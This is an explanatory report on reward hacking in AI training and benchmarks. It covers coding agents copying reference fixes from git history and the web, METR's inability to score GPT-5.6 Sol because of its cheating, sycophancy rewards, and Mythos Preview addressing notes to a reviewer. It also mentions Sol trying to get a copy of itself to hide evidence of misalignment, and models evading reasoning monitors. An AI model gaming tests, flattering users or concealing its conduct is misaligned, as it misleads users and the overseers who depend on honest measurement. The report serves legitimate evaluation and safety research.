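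OpenAI based this reward on its own idea of a playful style, not on users' ratings, and applied it during training only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The model uses the same weights for every personality, so a habit learned in one can appear in the others.

Fine-tuning probably helped the habit spread to later models. Developers often fine-tune on rollouts from earlier RL runs. If some of those rollouts mention goblins, the new model learns to mention them more often in its own rollouts, which may then be used to train the next model. OpenAI found many examples with the two words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

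OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, not to mention them.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

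Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects users' reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that it is also less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will object when a model cheats, which alerts the company to the flaw.

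Cursor's two examples support this only in part. Users who got a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded those cases, so their annoyance could not affect training. Cursor says it discovered the problem with clarifying questions through its monitoring. Engineers still had to look for the problem, as they did when Composer 2.5 exploited leftover files in simulated tasks.

GPT-4o is a harder case for the argument because user approval was part of the problem. Users did expose the sycophancy, but through public complaints after the full release. The ratings and the A/B test had favored the update, so a company that relied only on its reward signal would have kept it.

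People may also be poor judges of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

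Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows what happens as such a signal gets more weight. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting chatbots on real users:

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
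| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not asked to leave. The reward model only predicted reactions, and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* argues that using real feedback directly reduces the risk of hacking. Real reactions would not have corrected the problem here, though, because the 28% came from real users, who gave more hearts to the chatbot with the worst helpfulness score.

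Cursor's argument is more convincing for coding. A developer who asked for working code will often find out if it doesn't work, and may then remove the edit or complain, whereas someone who asks whether a business idea is good may never find out that the chatbot was only being agreeable. Even in coding, the argument covers only faults that users notice in time. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, so an edit with a security hole found three weeks later would still have counted as a success in training.

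Cursor expects agents to work for hours between messages. Users would then give feedback less often, but they could judge a complete result, which should make it harder for an agent to gain reward by putting off a risky edit. Users would also have far more code to check before deciding whether they are satisfied.

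## How Laguna M.1 and Opus 4.8 raised coding scores by looking up answers

Developers usually track an RL run by testing the model on public benchmarks while it trains. In May 2026 the AI company Poolside published a case in which the scores were misleading. A run of its coding model, Laguna M.1, had gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks. The score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not risen to match, so the team suspected reward hacking. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the agent had been finding and copying the reference solutions.

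If the 20% means percentage points, Friday's score was about 44%. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* lists a score of 49.2% for the released model, averaged over four attempts at the benchmark, after Poolside removed the leaked solutions from the test environments. A judge model and human reviewers found no significant reward hacking in those attempts. Poolside doesn't explain how the released version relates to the weekend one, but the gap between their scores suggests that copying added roughly 15 points.

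### Why the answers were available

The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. For each task, the benchmark's developers took a change that a project had already made, restored the code to the version just before it, and wrote instructions asking for the same change. Hidden tests then check the agent's work. This is an easy way to get realistic tasks with tests and a known solution, but the solution is already public.

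In many cases the answer was also inside the test environment. Programmers record versions of their code with a program called git, which keeps the later versions even when someone goes back to an earlier one. In one attempt, the agent searched the whole git history for a term from its task, found the later change that did what the task asked, and displayed it in full.

Poolside deleted the later versions, and agents then tried to download the project from GitHub, which hosts it. Blocking GitHub was awkward because other parts of the benchmark used it to install software, and an agent may have good reason to read the code of a library its project depends on. Even with GitHub blocked, agents searched web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, where a different release of the same project may contain the answer. Some of these searches failed.

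Cutting off the web entirely would rule out some tasks. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to extract a game's moves from a YouTube video. GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the moves instead.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro. A repair could block the exact steps an agent had used but leave the answer available by another route. The team now tests each repair by replaying the old attempt and running new ones.

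Poolside has not said whether Laguna's training tasks also leaked answers, but another team's tasks did. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, on one group of tasks in an early run, agents copied exposed reference code in 12.33% of rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward. Rollouts with copying were therefore about 3.5 times as likely as average to earn a positive reward. A model trained this way would learn to look for answers and could do the same on a benchmark.

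### Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8

Cursor measured how often Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did this at Max, its highest effort setting. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an auditing agent that examined 731 of the model's attempts at SWE-bench Pro. The agent read the problem statement and the full record of each attempt, then judged whether the model had retrieved the known answer. The agent was not shown whether the attempt had passed, so it could not treat a pass as a sign of copying.

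In 57% of the attempts, Opus found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the git history. Opus had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful attempts.

Sometimes the environment contained a hint that an answer existed. One task, from a related benchmark, was based on a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

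Cursor then built a stricter harness. It replaces the project's history with a single version before the agent starts and restores the original only for scoring. It also blocks the network, apart from a list of package registries that agents may need for installing software. The SWE-bench Pro scores changed as follows:

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
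| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 |

Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when it could not copy, a much smaller drop than the 63% might suggest. If the audited attempts are the ones behind the 87.1%, about 55 points came from copied answers and 32 from the model's own work, so it could solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a frontier model that had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. When only the test result counts, an agent can find it easier to copy an answer even if it is able to solve the task.

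The 14.1 points are only an estimate of how much retrieval added. Agents at Poolside had looked for solutions in package registries, which Cursor's harness still allows, so some retrieval may remain. But blocking the web also removes documentation that an honest programmer would use. The result for Composer 2.5 is more credible because it is unflattering to Cursor. Jain writes that Cursor does not treat its standard SWE-bench Pro score as reliable.

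### Differences between models and prompts

GPT models generally lost less in the strict harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max lost 9.1 points, GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4, with both GPT models at their highest tested setting.

Luo and colleagues took SWE-bench Pro tasks that several models from the same company had passed, and measured the share on which each model had at least one confirmed case of cheating. The share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. The Anthropic figures rest on only 36 to 49 tasks, and network access varied between tests. A model that stops copying may also fail the task, which removes that task from the count. But Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so most of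 the improvement is real.

The wording of the prompt affects how often models cheat. Jain found more hacking attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Poolside added an instruction not to use online solutions or copy from elsewhere in the git project, which reduced the cheating but did not end it.

The best evidence on prompts comes from NVIDIA. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual after removing later versions from the git history. The default prompt neither allowed nor forbade looking up solutions. The alternative told the agent to build its own solution from the code provided. These are the shares of tasks solved in a single attempt:

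| Model | Default prompt, web open | Default prompt, web blocked | Own-work prompt, web open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Asking for original work lowered the scores about as much as blocking the web did, and it also stopped most of the searching. A panel of judge models found attempted shortcuts in 61–90% of rollouts with the default prompt, compared with 10–14% with the prompt asking for original work. Blocking the web barely changed the default-prompt rate. Qwen's lead over DeepSeek also shrank from 9 points to 3.5, so more than half of it had come from looking up answers.

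Ludwig and colleagues ran the same comparison on DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks. The models tried shortcuts there too but rarely found anything useful, and the own-work prompt had no consistent effect on their scores.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested what models do when the answer isn't available to look up. Nine models got 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects, with the network blocked and no later versions of the code in the git history. Eight of the models searched for the answer anyway. They typically tried to solve the task first, and when they got stuck, they searched the history, then git's internal storage, and then the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code. Gui thinks the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiment did not examine how the models were trained.

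The ninth model, Opus 4.8, hardly searched. Its only flagged action was checking installed packages while working on a build failure, which is normal. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit. However, Gui used a different prompt and harness from Cursor's, and Gui's agents could read the code and propose a fix but not edit anything. Cursor's 57% is therefore a poor guide to how often Opus 4.8 would copy in other set-ups.

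### Memorised answers and faulty tests

An agent may not need to search for a solution if the model saw it during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one reason the company abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given part of one task's description, GPT-5.2 named the right class and method and gave the exact condition that the fix had added.

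Sealing the environment does not stop models from recalling answers from memory. In NVIDIA's tests with the web blocked, the judges still found successful shortcuts in 24–34% of rollouts under the default prompt. Most of these probably came from memory, since the team had cleaned the git history. The share fell below 9% when the prompt asked for original work, yet scores stayed level or rose slightly. The models may not have needed to recall answers, or they may have kept doing so without mentioning it, which a judge reading the record would miss.

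OpenAI's other reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those. One hidden test requires a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved all the others would score around 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

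Faulty tests can raise scores by accepting unfinished work or lower them by rejecting good work. An agent that has copied or remembered the original fix will still pass a test that is too strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter that the task did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the remembered detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

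OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement because its tests had found fewer memorised answers there and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice in July 2026, after OpenAI estimated from a similar audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the project history.

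### When looking something up is cheating

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists searching GitHub for the exact wording of an issue as a possible route to reward hacking. Many programmers with a bug in an open-source library would start with the same search, and they would be glad to find that the maintainers had already fixed it.

Adams and colleagues describe a harder case, from a Terminal-Bench task about reconstructing an image-rendering program. The agent found smallpt, a small published renderer, on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. They decline to call this cheating outright, because much of software engineering involves relating new problems to ones that somebody has already solved.

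Researchers define cheating differently. Gui counts an agent as cheating when it seeks information that dates from after the task's starting point or contains the answer. Gui treats ordinary browsing of the history and writing a fix from memory as honest. Ludwig and colleagues count code written from a remembered fix as a shortcut. Luo and colleagues confirm a violation only when there is evidence of a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. They call other passes without a real solution "unearned". Two of them independently labelled 39 attempts and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34. Agreement corrected for chance was much weaker (a kappa of 0.25, where 1 is perfect) because nearly all the labels were the same.

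An agent's success in copying a fix, however innocent, is little evidence of how it would handle a bug that nobody has fixed, so its intent doesn't change how to interpret its score. Intent does matter for judging the model, and one should know what the agent had been told before calling its behaviour misconduct. Copying under NVIDIA's default prompt broke no stated rule, so the 10–14% of rollouts in which models tried shortcuts after being told not to are more worrying than the 61–90% under the default prompt. Poolside uses its added instruction partly so that it can fairly penalize an agent that ignores it. METR had to make its own decision about cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

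Readers can check some of these judgements themselves, because Poolside has published every attempt from the final evaluations of a later model, according to its *Introducing Laguna S 2.1*.

### How much of the gain remains

In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard harness, with both at Max. In the strict harness the gain was 6.0 points, about 40% of the apparent gain. Composer 2.5 scored 71.6% in the strict harness, below the 73.7% that Cursor had published for Composer 2. The older score came from a different set-up, so it's unclear how much Composer improved on this benchmark.

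Dan and colleagues describe a separate effort from September 2026, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which repaired 102 SWE-bench Pro tasks. It also blocked code-hosting sites and hid test files to keep models from looking up answers. With these leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes.

Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, made their own version of the benchmark, repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and dropping 89. When a hidden test required something missing from the instructions, engineers added it. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve the task from the new instructions. In one task, the tests required an application's name without its ".app" ending, but the instructions had never said so. No system had solved this task before the repair, but all five in the comparison did afterwards.

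The new version blocks all of the agents' network connections except the one to the model. It also grades their code in a fresh copy of the environment, because some agents that couldn't download a software package forged one. The forgeries passed in the agents' own environments but failed in the fresh copy.

Under these conditions, Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%, and the small Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2%. Flaws in the old benchmark evidently caused many of the failures on it, and probably some of Opus 4.8's failures in Cursor's strict harness too. Newer models may also depend less on copying. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its attempts.

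The near-perfect scores may be slightly too high. One of the two audits behind the repairs examined tasks that Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 had failed, so it was more likely to catch faults that hurt those models than faults that helped them. Memorisation is the larger uncertainty, because all the fixes were public before these models came out, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions do not rule it out. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench try to limit memorisation by continually collecting new issues.

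## Why METR could not measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol

When Cursor found that Opus 4.8 had been copying answers, it sealed the benchmark and ran the model again. METR had no similarly easy fix when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its estimate of how long a task Sol could handle was either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which Sol had cheated, and METR endorsed neither figure.

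### From human times to a time horizon

METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The horizon reflects the difficulty of tasks rather than how long an agent can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. An agent often finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

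METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of 4 and 9 hours, for example, give 6 hours. For tasks without reliable times, it relies on estimates.
2. The agent makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks.
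3. Software and staff flag attempts that look like cheating, and several reviewers decide whether to rescore them.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results and finds where it crosses 50%.

If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's horizon, such a curve can take the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. With β = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

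Actual success rates vary more from task to task than the curve predicts. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why a few long tasks decide the result

A strong agent solves nearly all the short tasks, so the point where its curve crosses 50% depends mostly on the long ones, and METR has few of those. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the version of the test METR used for Sol, has only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. In May 2026, a month before the Sol evaluation, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

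A small invented test shows how unstable such estimates can be. Suppose an agent solves eight of ten four-hour tasks, and the only other tasks are ten that take 16 hours. The fitted horizon then depends on the longer tasks as follows:

| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 12 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 28 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 141 hours |
| 8 of 10 | none, because the curve is flat and never reaches 50% |

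Going from six successes to seven on the long tasks multiplies the estimated horizon by five, because the curve becomes so flat that it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the test. A better result can also lower the estimate. If an agent with seven successes on the long tasks solved nine of the four-hour tasks instead of eight, its estimated horizon would fall from 141 hours to 38, because doing better on the shorter tasks makes the curve steeper. METR's test has many more tasks of many different lengths, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

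### Three figures for one model

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

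The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which underrates a model that could have done the work honestly, as Opus 4.8 could on most of the SWE-bench Pro tasks whose answers it had looked up. Counting cheating as success overrates a model that could not have, because exploiting a flaw in a test is a different skill from writing the program the test was meant to check.

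Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated can distort the estimate of its ability. Suppose Sol made six attempts at one long task, with one honest success, two honest failures and three cases of cheating. Its success rate would be 17% under the standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, 33% with the cheating left out and 67% with the cheating counted as success. The 33% is a good estimate only if Sol was equally likely to cheat whether an attempt was going well or badly. And if Sol had cheated all six times, leaving those attempts out would remove the task from the evaluation. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which is why the interval is so wide.

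METR said that none of the three figures robustly measured Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the standard rule puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

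The trend is weak evidence because it only shows what to expect from a typical new model, and Sol could have been exceptional. The benchmark scores are better evidence, although cheating may have inflated them too, given how often Sol cheated on SWE-bench Pro. But inflation would make Sol look stronger than it was, so if the scores didn't put it far ahead, its real ability probably wasn't far ahead either.

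Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning, because METR did not publish the scores with its evaluation. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassured METR. OpenAI had noticed and reported bad behaviour during its own use of the model, including Sol's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

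### The smaller gap for GPT-5.4

METR had seen models cheat on its tests before. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, these models disavowed cheating and showed they knew users did not want it.

METR added GPT-5.4 to its public chart in April 2026. Smith's AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives the model's horizon as 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success. If those figures are right, counting cheating as success slightly more than doubled GPT-5.4's horizon, whereas it multiplied Sol's by at least 23.

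Sol probably cheated more, but that may not explain the whole difference. Both of GPT-5.4's figures are below 16 hours, the limit up to which METR still trusts its tasks. Sol's estimate under the strictest rule was near the top of that range, so a few extra successes could push it far beyond 16 hours, as in the invented test.

### Whether time horizons have levelled off

METR has since extended the test with tasks that take people much longer and others that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the new results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper reported a doubling time of about seven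 months since 2019.

This is evidence against a plateau that some people expected RL to cause. Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

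The trend comes mainly from tasks that a program can check, which also suit RL best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

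Agents do less well on everyday research work, too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve fitted to the two October figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50% success rate at a little over two hours. The March figures give about 50 minutes. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but the results suggest that the 50% horizon on real work doubled about every five months, and that a working week is still nearly 20 times longer. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

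Naam uses data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about what agents can do in practice, and that the gap between the chart and practice is widening. Part of the gap comes from how METR defines a horizon. It times people who are new to the material, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers, and they probably need longer than a researcher who knows the codebase. METR also warns that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Naam is right that a one-week horizon does not mean an agent can do a researcher's work for a week. But in OpenAI's figures, the success rate on both groups of tasks at least doubled in seven months, so they do not show a plateau.

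### Whether RL teaches models to cheat

Because RL reinforces any rollout that passes, it can easily teach a model to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to consider that models may have learned cheating strategies in training. It is harder to show that RL caused a particular model to cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on data processing, log analysis, program optimization and file reconstruction. Every task had an honest solution, but the environment also offered shortcuts like those that ordinary test set-ups leave open. In one task, searching a large log for matching records took about eight tool calls, but in one attempt o3 found an index file meant for the grader and copied the answers in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never loaded the trained model,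 and submitted made-up scores with an empty model file.

Fixed rules classified each attempt from its log. Thaman checked 100 of these decisions by hand and disagreed with three. The hard versions of the tasks had the same shortcuts but needed more honest work. The table gives the percentage of attempts with cheating for eight of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
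| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The two DeepSeek models are the most useful comparison, because they share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero by RL alone. R1-Zero cheated over 20 times as often as V3 on the standard tasks, and the gap was similar in all four task families. Greater ability is unlikely to explain the gap, since R1-Zero solved only slightly more of the tasks than V3 (81.2% compared with 77.8%).

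Thaman describes this as an observational comparison, because the models differ in all their training after pretraining. R1-Zero had RL but lacked the fine-tuning that might have taught it to behave like a helpful assistant. The missing fine-tuning could account for some or even most of the gap. A cleaner experiment would give copies of one model the same RL, some on tasks with loopholes and others on tasks without them.

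Thaman also finds that, at each company, the models that rely more on RL for reasoning cheat more. OpenAI's results fit this well, with rates rising from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. The Anthropic comparison is less convincing. Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as more of an RL reasoning model than the later Sonnet 4.5, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began large-scale reasoning RL only in late 2025, around the time of the 4.5 models. If so, the two models with no detected cheating on standard tasks went through plenty of RL, and how often a model cheats must also depend on the training tasks and the rest of its training.

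All 13 models cheated more on the hard tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. This is a problem for METR because shortcuts save the most work on long tasks, which determine the time horizon. Cheating also rose sharply at the fifth step of a series, the first step whose result the agent could not check itself.

When Thaman moved answer files out of reach, protected the grading files and checked each step, the average rate at which models used loopholes fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models had mostly been able to do the work without the loopholes.

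### Newer models and different prompts

High capability does not have to bring frequent cheating. In Thaman's test, Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of the standard tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but only o3 cheated on them. Newer models differ even more. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

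| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least and is also the first public model that OpenAI rates as highly capable of AI self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, while open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

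These rates can't be compared with Thaman's or METR's, because each rate depends on how tempting the shortcuts are and what the prompt allows. METR believes that its harness's prompts and the exact wording of its tasks affect how often it sees cheating. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that small changes to the prompt could have a large effect.

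Prompts do not always help much, though. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Prompting them to consider whether their results were valid lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognized as invalid. NVIDIA's prompt asking for original work had a much larger effect on SWE-bench Multilingual. Telling agents what to do instead of looking up the fix may be more effective than a general reminder, but the tasks and models also differed.

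The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra also needs some caution because a model that recognizes a test may behave better there than in ordinary use. METR had a similar worry in June. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Gray Swan's published rates don't show that recognizing the test improved the model's behavior, and Luo and colleagues also found much less cheating by GPT-6 Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro.

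Even a real cheating rate of 0.8% may be too high for an agent in constant use. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day and that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero. If the opportunities were independent, an agent with a 0.8% rate would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them.

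## What Claude Mythos Preview and two experiments show about flawed training tasks

Thaman could not show that loopholes in training tasks cause cheating, because R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 differed in other ways too. Anthropic has come closer by twice training models on tasks with known loopholes to see what else they would learn. It has also described what went wrong in the real training run of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026.

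### Notes to an imaginary reviewer

In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of RL on Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared in tasks whose prompts did not. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats to its answers.

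Training rewards can explain both habits. An honesty reward that penalizes false confidence but not needless caution will favour answers that hedge every sentence. A note to a reviewer may lead a judge model to excuse a weakness in the code. If this happens even occasionally, rollouts with notes will tend to score above average. The notes can then spread to tasks without a reviewer, much as the goblins did in the GPT-5 models.

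Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model picked up these habits, changed the environments so that training would not produce the habits again, and resumed training. This is more thorough than penalizing the notes, which would have given the model one more rule to exploit. But going back to a checkpoint loses little training only if somebody notices the problem within days. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect a tendency to reward hack until late in training.

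### Why checking fell behind

After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic built tools to catch such problems sooner. They began as a few classifiers and grew into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. Software could flag a suspicious environment, but a person had to decide whether the flag was right, and someone had to fix the problem.

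Flawed tasks can get past both a monitor and reviewers. In a hypothetical example, a company makes 1,000 environments a week and 100 of them are flawed. Its monitor flags 90 of the flawed ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so reviewers have 180 flags to check. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the 90 correct flags, 18 flawed environments go into training along with the 10 that the monitor missed. If production doubles and the reviewers can still check only 200 flags a week, the backlog grows by 160 flags a week.

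Anthropic reports that its monitors missed some flawed environments and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. The company has since been tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

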